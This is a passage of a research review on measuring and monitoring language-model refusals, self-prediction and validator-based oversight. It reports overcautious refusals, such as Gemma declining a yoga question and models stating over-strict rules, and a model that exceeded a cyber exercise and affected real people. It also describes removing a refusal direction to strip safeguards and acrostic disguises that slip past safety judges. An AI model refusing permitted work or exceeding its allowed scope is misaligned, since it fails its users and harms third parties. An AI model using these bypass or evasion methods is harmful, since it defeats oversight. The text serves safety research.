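Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the variant does so in half of its attempts. If the variant makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor, each one gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 1,000 replies from the variant, about 500 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, which is the correct rate. If we sampled 1,000 replies from the original model instead, most likely none would be harmful.

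In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. It can fail if the variant rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original model would give, because a few replies with very large weights then dominate the average. It also requires the probability of each full reply under both models, which developers of closed models can compute but outside testers usually cannot.

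Small changes in a request could shift the rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording was not meant to get past the safety training. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues could still predict the average and worst rates on new requests from estimates for many others.

### A direction that controls refusal

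A model computes its token probabilities from internal vectors called activations. These vectors lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers can look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a property of the text.

Finding such a direction shows that the model's activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. The comparison of hidden states in the study of SAGE had this limitation. To test for a cause, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

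Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's activations that governed refusal. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

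The removal shows that these models need the direction to refuse, and adding it is enough to produce a refusal. Their scores on most ability tests hardly changed after the removal, so general damage did not cause the loss of refusals. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, did fall consistently.

Neither intervention shows what the direction represents. Adding it may have led Gemma to represent the yoga request as dangerous, or it may have only triggered a refusal, which Gemma then followed with a typical justification. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They caution that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

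*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) gave an early sign that a model's activations contain usable information about whether a request is harmful. Adding a refusal direction to the activations for every request raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. Adding it only when the activations resembled those for harmful requests raised refusals for harmful requests and hardly changed them for harmless ones. The researchers built this link between harm detection and refusal themselves, so the experiment does not show that models use such a link when they refuse.

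### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model that represented harmfulness and refusal as the same thing could hardly recognize a harmful request and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different signals at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that a chat program adds to show where the request ends.

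The model accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. Similarly, the activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming decision to refuse or comply at the end of the prompt.

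Zhao and colleagues derived a direction from each point. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the two had different roles.

The researchers therefore asked the models for an explicit judgment. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

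The effect of the harmfulness direction is good evidence that it influences the model's verdict, since a direction that merely triggered refusals would not make a model answer "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the verdict "harmless" and a word of refusal. Adding the direction may have pushed the model toward "No" regardless of its judgment. In one example that supports this explanation, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though the request was no safer.

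A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a similar concern, pointing out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may indeed act shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. Neutral labels in the test, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would better separate the two explanations. The bomb example also suggests that a tendency to refuse can distort a yes-or-no judgment, which matters for studies that rely on prompted verdicts.

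The separation helps explain why some jailbreaks work. For certain kinds, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. This matches how some models label a disguised request harmful in one prompt and comply with it in another. Zhao and colleagues also report that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a classifier called Latent Guard. It was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that developers can use to filter requests, was 17.8% accurate on them. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. According to the abstract, it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across the kinds of jailbreak tested. The harmfulness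 direction varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did, so a classifier built from one set of harms may work less well on others.

Harm can also become apparent only after the model has started to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) checks for this by inserting the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the activations there. The signal of harm became clearer as a harmful reply went on, and it was much clearer at the inserted markers than at the reply's own tokens. The markers change what the model reads, so they may prompt it to reassess the text rather than reveal an assessment it had already made. Either would be useful for monitoring, but only an earlier assessment would mean that the model recognized the harm while it was writing.

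### Refusal probes and outside evaluators

Developers can also compare a model's internal signal of refusal with the verdict of a separate safety model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) call disagreement between the two a "refusal gap" in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*. They detect refusals with a probe that reads the model's activations, because searching replies for phrases such as "I apologize" misses refusals worded in unfamiliar ways. One version of the probe measures how far the activations point along a refusal direction like that of Arditi and colleagues. Another is a classifier trained on examples of refusals and non-refusals.

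The evaluator gives each request a score *s* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for requests that are more likely to be unsafe. If the probe detects a refusal of a request the evaluator rates as safe, the case counts as over-refusal, with a gap of 1 − *s*. If the probe detects no refusal of a request the evaluator rates as unsafe, the case counts as under-refusal, with a gap of *s*. For example, refusing a request with a score of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.9. Chen and colleagues then trained another model to write varied requests that make the gap as large as possible, with extra weight for whichever kind of disagreement was rarer at the time.

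Chen and colleagues' method found more varied test requests than earlier methods and scored higher on their measure of quality. At its best, the probe based on a refusal direction agreed with the evaluators more closely than the trained classifier did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier overfit its training examples. But agreement with an evaluator is an indirect test of a refusal probe, since a perfect probe would disagree with the evaluator whenever the model refused a harmless request.

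The gap also depends on how good the evaluator is. On a set of jailbreaks, five safety evaluators had F1 scores between 80% and 96%, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Some of the model's apparent failures will therefore be the evaluator's mistakes, and a system that searches for disagreement is likely to find many of these mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can be wrong, especially about requests written to be difficult, and suggest using several evaluators or human reviewers.

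The evaluator scores only the request, so safety advice in reply to a dangerous question would count as under-refusal even if the evaluator were perfect.

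## What models say about their own refusals and what they do

A tester can also ask a model directly whether it would refuse, which requires no access to its probabilities or activations. The tester can ask about a particular request or about the model's general rule. In the two main studies of this kind, models predicted their responses to single requests quite well but often broke the rules they had stated.

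### Forecasting a refusal

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, each in three wordings. A third of the requests were borderline, and the rest were split evenly among four other levels: clearly safe, edgy but benign, likely harmful and clearly harmful. For each wording, the model first predicted whether it would refuse, gave its confidence from 1 to 5, and rated the harm. It then received the same wording in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier labeled its reply. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

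Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that answers most requests could score well by always forecasting an answer. Gondil therefore used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. A hit is a refusal that the model forecast. A false alarm is a forecast of refusal for a request that the model then answers. Sensitivity (*d*′) and bias (*c*) are

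*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

The function *z* gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a given share of the area below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.95) is about 1.64 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. A model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 3.3 and a *c* of 0. A second model with 99% hits and 17% false alarms also has a *d*′ of about 3.3, but its *c* is −0.69. It separates the two kinds of request as well as the first model does but forecasts refusal too readily.

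The next table gives the results for the four models, all since replaced by newer versions. The calibration error is the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Model | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* | Calibration error | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Share of forecasts at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
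| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Llama was about as sensitive as the Claude models but much less accurate, because it forecast many refusals that never came. Among requests that it consistently answered, 31% of its forecasts were wrong. (Its *d*′ and *c* imply a false-alarm rate of only 22%, so the published figures for Llama do not quite fit together.)

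Confidence was informative for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could rely on its forecasts at confidence 5 and send the other 15%, about 80% of which were right, to a human reviewer. Doing the same with Llama would mean relying on its less accurate forecasts, since its most confident ones were right only 76% of the time and its less confident ones about 94%.

### Requests near the boundary

Forecasts were much less accurate for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 96.4% on requests it always answered and 66.0% on those it usually answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.8% and 77.8%. Gondil reports that sensitivity fell by 40% to 75% near the refusal boundary, for example from 1.78 to 0.51 in GPT-5.2.

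That fall in sensitivity does not measure how well GPT-5.2 tells refusals from answers, because the "safe" group contains no refusals and so has no hit rate. With three wordings, a request belongs to that group only if the model refused none of them. Gondil's correction for extreme rates, (hits + 0.5) / (refusals + 1), then gives a hit rate of 0.5, and *z*(0.5) is 0. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate in this group was 3.6%, which yields a *d*′ of 1.8 and accounts for the reported 1.78.

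Arithmetic explains some of the drop in accuracy. If a model answers two wordings of a request and refuses the third, the same forecast for all three can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2's forecasts near the boundary were about that accurate. The Claude models did somewhat better, at 75% to 79%, so they could sometimes predict which wording they would refuse. With three wordings, the refusal rate for a request can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This undermines Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely ambivalent, which rests on finding almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%.

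Errors peaked at the "likely harmful" level, where Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted its own response to 20.7% of requests, compared with 9.0% at the "borderline" level. The labels are misleading, because only 0.3% of borderline requests led to a refusal, while 57% of likely harmful ones did. Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but answered 60 times, and made the opposite error three times, which fits the finding that models often call a request harmful and then answer it. The Claude models predicted their replies to hate speech requests almost perfectly and did worst on weapons, whereas GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech.

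The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. The Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, which doesn't fit a yes-or-no forecast.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A model may forecast its own refusals correctly because it knows what chatbots usually refuse, without any introspection. Gondil did not have a second model make the same forecasts, so the study cannot rule this out. Suppose a forecaster knows only the harm level of each request and predicts a refusal for every request at the top two levels. If the model answers everything at the lowest two levels and refuses everything clearly harmful, this forecaster errs almost only on the 43% of likely harmful requests that the model answers. Those make up about 7% of the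 set, so the forecaster is right about 93% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 was.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions. Their nine evaluations covered other kinds of behavior, including caving to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy as an agent. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the correlation was 0.28 when models predicted the behavior of "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when a model's behavior was compared with other models' predictions about themselves.

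The models behaved differently from one another, so self-knowledge could have improved their predictions. On the evaluations of agents' compliance with policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no more self-knowledge than older ones. Larger models predicted better because they were better at predicting AI assistants in general.

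The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. These results don't directly concern forecasts of whether a model will refuse a single request, which Gondil's models made far more accurately. But until someone runs the same control on refusals, the results make general knowledge the likelier explanation for that accuracy.

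### Stated rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of harm. Five questions covered what the model does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would sum up its policy in one sentence. A judge model then sorted each policy into one of four types:

- An absolute rule refuses every request in the category.
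- A conditional rule refuses unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- An adaptive rule also depends on framing, for example whether the request is fictional.
- An opaque policy is too vague to test, or the model declines to state one.

The models received prompts from three benchmarks in separate conversations, which produced 47,496 observations. The main source was SORRY-Bench, which has 450 prompts meant to be harmful and 9,000 rewordings of them in slang, with misspellings or in other languages. The consistency score is the share of scored prompts for which the model's behavior matched its rule.

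| Model | Absolute / conditional / adaptive / opaque | Consistency | Consistency, absolute rules | SORRY-Bench refusals: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 / 9 / 3 / 13 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 94% → 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 / 4 / 32 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 67% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 / 4 / 7 / 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 66% → 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 / 5 / 4 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 56% → 19% |

DeepSeek and Llama claimed to refuse without exception in more than three-quarters of the categories but complied with most of the prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most consistent but gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories. It declined to share its policy on hate speech. All four models stated an absolute rule against advice on poisoning animals, yet their scores in that category ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

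### Problems with the audit

The score depends less on the stated rules than it appears to. For every SORRY-Bench prompt, all three types of rule lead to the prediction that the model will refuse, and all 14,072 violations came from SORRY-Bench. A model's score is therefore close to its refusal rate on those prompts.

The rule types also seem to have been tested on different prompts. In Mittal's examples, an absolute rule is tested on about 200 prompts per category, most of them rewordings, but an adaptive rule is tested only on the ten originals, which models refuse far more often. The number of violations is consistent with this. GPT-4.1 stated mostly adaptive rules, which scored 0.64, while its other rules scored 0.32. Its lead over DeepSeek may therefore come largely from the scoring.

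Some categories are not plainly harmful. DeepSeek said it would always refuse "religious proselytizing" and then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. GPT-4.1 broke its rule on unauthorized legal advice by drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey. Most users would want this help, so the fault lies in the models' stated rules rather than their replies. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may push models toward stricter commitments than they would otherwise make. The questions ask for concrete criteria and list "I refuse by default" as the first option.

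The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which Mittal describes as external to the four models although it is one of them. This overlap probably had little effect on how the rules were sorted, since GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed on 87% of all rules and on 96% of DeepSeek's own. Most disagreements concerned o4-mini. GPT-4o classified 13 more of o4-mini's policies as opaque, which would roughly double the share that o4-mini failed to state. But DeepSeek also judged whether ambiguous replies were refusals, and GPT-4o did not recheck those judgments.

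Two other choices affect the measured refusal rates. When the filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked a prompt before o4-mini could answer, Mittal counted the block as a refusal by the model, which may have raised its score. Mittal also labeled most replies by searching for 48 refusal phrases. If those phrases are all in English, like the examples given, a long refusal in Chinese would count as compliance, and the drop in refusals for reworded prompts would look larger than it is.

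### Why forecasts can succeed where rules fail

The two studies have no model in common, so their results may differ partly because the models do. But one model could produce both results. Suppose it receives 100 requests, 70 harmless and 30 harmful. It answers all the harmless ones, refuses 20 of the harmful ones and answers the other ten. If it forecasts refusal for exactly the 30 harmful requests, its forecasts are right 90% of the time. If it instead states that it refuses all harmful requests, and the researcher scores only those 30, its consistency is 67%. If slang and misspellings then reduce its refusals to ten, its consistency falls to 33%.

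Three differences between the studies work in this direction. First, a model forecasting its reply sees the exact request, whereas a model stating a rule has to cover a whole category without seeing examples. Second, Gondil used the same wording for the forecast and the reply, while most of Mittal's prompts were rewordings. Third, Gondil gave credit for every correct forecast that the model would answer, and these forecasts are easy to get right when most requests are mild. Almost all of Mittal's score came from prompts that the model was supposed to refuse.

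A rule can also fail because it is cruder than the behavior it describes. A model that refuses to help stalkers but explains how to find a lost relative has a reasonable policy on privacy. If the model summarizes this policy as "I always refuse", the audit will find violations, even if the model could correctly predict both replies.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. They trained one model on questions about its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as "What would have been the second character of your response?", and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model then predicted its own replies to new kinds of prompts better than the second model predicted them, it presumably had information that the second lacked.

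Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap. In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

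They suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Refusals may be easier to simulate than stories, because the first few words of a reply usually determine whether it is a refusal. Self-prediction gave no advantage on a question closer to safety, whether a model would change its answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

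These 2024 models are now obsolete, and researchers still dispute what the result means. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, whereas Song and colleagues compared very similar models and found no self-advantage in judgments about language. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found no self-advantage when models judged whether they had written a text at high or low temperature. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but does not treat it as proof that models examine their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). A model that simulates its own reply uses information that outsiders lack, but it need not represent anything about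 its internal states.

Repetitions of the test have given conflicting results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: B" would affect Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model on a wide range of edits to realistic prompts. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. They suggest that the advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or that on such varied material both models were still learning the target's general behavior and would need more data before any private information could help.

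Training can improve self-prediction without producing introspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) scores models by how much better they predict their own behavior than a simple guess based on what they usually do. Reinforcement learning raised the average score in three families of open models, but tests across models gave no clear sign that the gains came from inside knowledge. Without such training, even strong models made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that a misleading sentence would not affect their answer to a school mathematics problem, but it changed the answer in at least nine of ten attempts.

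Other evidence suggests that models have some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped an observer predict its behavior more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested refusals directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its decision to refuse or comply would change if the prompt no longer assigned the user a role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. The training examples described the original model's behavior, but training slightly changed when the model refused. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 63% of the time, compared with 79% and 82% in two tests of flattery and suggestibility. This required a penalty that kept the model's behavior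 close to the original. Without it, the explanations fit the old behavior better.

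## What the gaps mean for self-evaluation and oversight

When a model rejects text it has written, its developer can withhold the text, have the model rewrite it, or use the judgment as training data. All three work better when the model is better at judging text than at writing it. But the same gap means that a model's good answers to questions about safety are not enough to show that it will behave well.

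A serious example occurred in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

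Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and asked the model about the exercise's scope. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A direct question draws attention to possible victims in a way the task does not, so the answer may not match any assessment the model made while it worked. Still, a tester who had only asked the question would have expected the model not to attack.

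### Why more agreement can mean worse oversight

A validator's usefulness depends on how many of the generator's errors it catches, which the agreement rate does not measure. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, and its validator accepts every good one. The table compares three cases.

| | 10 wrong outputs, validator misses 2 | 10 wrong outputs, validator misses 8 | 2 wrong outputs, validator misses none |
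|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 92 | 98 | 98 |
| Agreement between generator and validator | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Errors caught | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 2.2% | 8.2% | 0% |

If the validator never rejects a good output, agreement equals 1 − *e*(1 − *m*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *m* is the share of those errors that the validator misses. Agreement rises when the generator makes fewer errors or the validator misses more of them. Only an outside check on the outputs can distinguish these two causes. This is one way a more consistent model could also make more errors, as Mancoridis and Hitzig reported on weak evidence.

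A second validator helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each validator misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when they miss the same errors.

Even separate safety models can share a weakness. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on replies to harmful requests in Chinese, many of them disguised. Two of the disguises used acrostics, in which characters at fixed places in the text spell out a hidden message. All seven judges caught fewer of the unsafe replies with both of these disguises.

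### Do judges favor text they find probable?

A model's verdicts would be most useful if they were independent of what it tends to write. Early results on models' judgments of their own answers were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true. The probability a model assigned to "True" was a useful guide to whether the answer was right, especially in larger models, and it became more useful when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had sampled for the same question.

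That improvement may make the validator less independent of the generator. The extra samples show which answer the generator gives most often, so a validator that relies on them will tend to endorse that answer even when it is wrong.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) compared models' ratings of chatbot replies with people's preferences. When a model assigned a high probability to a reply's text, it tended to rate the reply more favorably than people did, whether or not it had written the reply. A model's preference for its own writing could therefore come partly from finding that text probable. If the same holds for factual and moral errors, a model will be most likely to approve the mistakes it is most likely to make.

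But the overlap is only partial. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on obscure facts, judgments ranked answers better than likelihoods did, which could not happen if the judgments only reflected the likelihoods.

A model may also be lenient toward an action because of where the action appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar et al., 2026) tested models as monitors of coding and tool use. The monitors overlooked risky or incorrect actions more often when judging them in the conversation that had produced them than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. Merely telling a monitor that an action was its own did not have this effect. A developer can therefore reduce the leniency by starting a new conversation for each review. A test that uses only prewritten actions will make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is.

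### Judging answers to hard questions

Checking an answer may be easier than finding one, and Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to use this in *UQ*. They collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. Without known answers, they needed models to screen proposed solutions before experts reviewed them.

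Nie and colleagues tested the screening on 500 difficult exam questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of such questions correctly but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. They also found that as models became more capable, their accuracy at judging answers rose faster than their accuracy at answering questions.

These two percentages are not directly comparable. Most of the answers were wrong, so a validator could score well by rejecting nearly everything. In the main comparison of validators, only 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting all 500 would have been 87% accurate. The next table shows what several validators accepted. The counts follow from the published percentages, and those for o3 are approximate because a few cases are missing.

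| Validator | Right answers accepted, of 65 | Wrong answers accepted, of 435 | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 59 | 386 | 21.6% | 13% |
| o3, simple question | 51 | 195 | 58.1% | 21% |
| o3, majority of five verdicts | 37 | 106 | 73.2% | 26% |
| o3, five verdicts all favorable | 9 | 25 | 83.8% | 26% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both approve after several checks | 16 | 24 | 85.4% | 40% |
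| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 87.0% | – |

Claude accepted 91% of the right answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them on these questions. Requiring five favorable verdicts from o3 instead of three cut the number of accepted answers, both right and wrong, to about a quarter, but the share that were right stayed at 26%. One would expect this if repeated verdicts from one model share most of their errors.

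The best validator combined two models and a three-stage check. In the first stage, a model reads only the answer, guesses the question, and compares its guess with the real one. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. At each stage, the model reviews its verdict repeatedly, and the answer has to pass every time. The validator raised the share of right answers from 13% of all candidates to 40% of those accepted, but it also discarded three-quarters of the right answers.

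On the unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used the three-stage check with o3 alone. In the exam test, 31% of the answers this setup accepted were right. The best answering model passed the check on 15% of the unsolved questions, and across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People were able to check 91 of these and confirmed only ten, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers had passed despite citing references that do not exist. The filter still saved experts a great deal of time, because they found the ten solutions without reading every model's answers to all 500 questions.

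A smaller check shows how a high agreement rate can make a validator look more reliable than it is. Human reviewers and the validator agreed on 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 25 of the questions, but two of the three answers the validator accepted were wrong.

The study also measured leniency as the share of a model's answers that a validator accepted minus the share that were right. With simple prompts, Gemini clearly favored its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage check with o3 removed most of this bias. But only about 13% of the answers were right, so a validator that accepted 13% at random would also show almost no bias on this measure. The o3 check accepted about 14% of answers, and more than two-thirds of those were wrong.

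Weak validators did not rank models reliably either. Four of the five answering models came first under at least one validator, and only the o3 check reproduced the true order. Better answerers were not always better judges, since o3 answered less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged more accurately. All of these models are now obsolete, and newer ones may judge such questions much better.

### Judging research proposals

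Some AI developers hope to use models to do AI safety research, including choosing what to work on. Often no test can show whether such a choice was right, so researchers have to use human judgment as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps proposal pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

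The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing by other researchers' scores would have matched the researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. Fable scored 48% when it reasoned briefly, and it was the only model that consistently improved with more reasoning.

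Part of the problem was that the models applied a different standard. Each proposal answered a motivating question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. The instructions asked both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. This is so far below chance that it suggests Fable was consistently using different criteria rather than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

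The human labels are also an uncertain standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A model could disagree with the labels and still be right about which project would work better.

TASTE measures only how well models judge proposals, so it does not show whether they are worse at judging proposals than at writing them. Its scores also cannot be compared directly with those from UQ, because UQ used different models and tested them on questions with known answers.

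For scientific ideas more broadly, the weak agreement between models and experts seems to be due partly to training. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A much smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the experts about as much as human reviewers agree with one another. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained to match them may learn that preference too.

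### Training on a model's own verdicts

Developers have trained models on AI feedback for several years. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, has two stages:

- The model answers harmful requests, criticizes each answer using a written principle, and revises it. Training then makes the revised answers more likely.
- A model reads two replies and chooses the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning.

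In the second stage, the feedback comes from the probabilities of the two answer options, so the explicit judgment becomes a training signal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) went further and used one model to generate and judge replies. The model wrote several replies to each instruction, scored them, and learned from the best and worst through DPO. Over three rounds, it improved at following instructions and at judging replies.

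Such training can improve outputs while making the validator less useful as a monitor. In the earlier example, the model makes ten errors in 100 outputs and its validator catches eight. Suppose training eliminates every kind of output that the validator rejects and leaves the rest in the same proportions. Two of every 92 outputs are then wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.2%. But the validator now accepts everything the model writes, including the remaining errors.

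Disagreement can also disappear because the validator gets worse. If training made the validator approve all 100 original outputs, agreement would again be 100%, but the error rate would still be 10%. In practice, training can change both the generator and the validator at once. RankAlign's training of the validator made the generator worse on some tasks, and SDGO changed which requests its models classified as harmful.

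Errors that the validator misses can become more common, because training on its verdicts rewards the answers that contain them. The validators in UQ often accepted answers with invented references. Training a model on those verdicts would reward it for inventing references whenever they made an answer look better.

A developer can preserve a warning signal by keeping some labeled examples out of training and using a separate validator for monitoring. The examples have to include errors that the training validator misses, because the trained model would look almost perfect on a set of only the errors that validator once caught. The separate validator helps only to the extent that it catches errors the training validator misses.

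### When a model suspects a test

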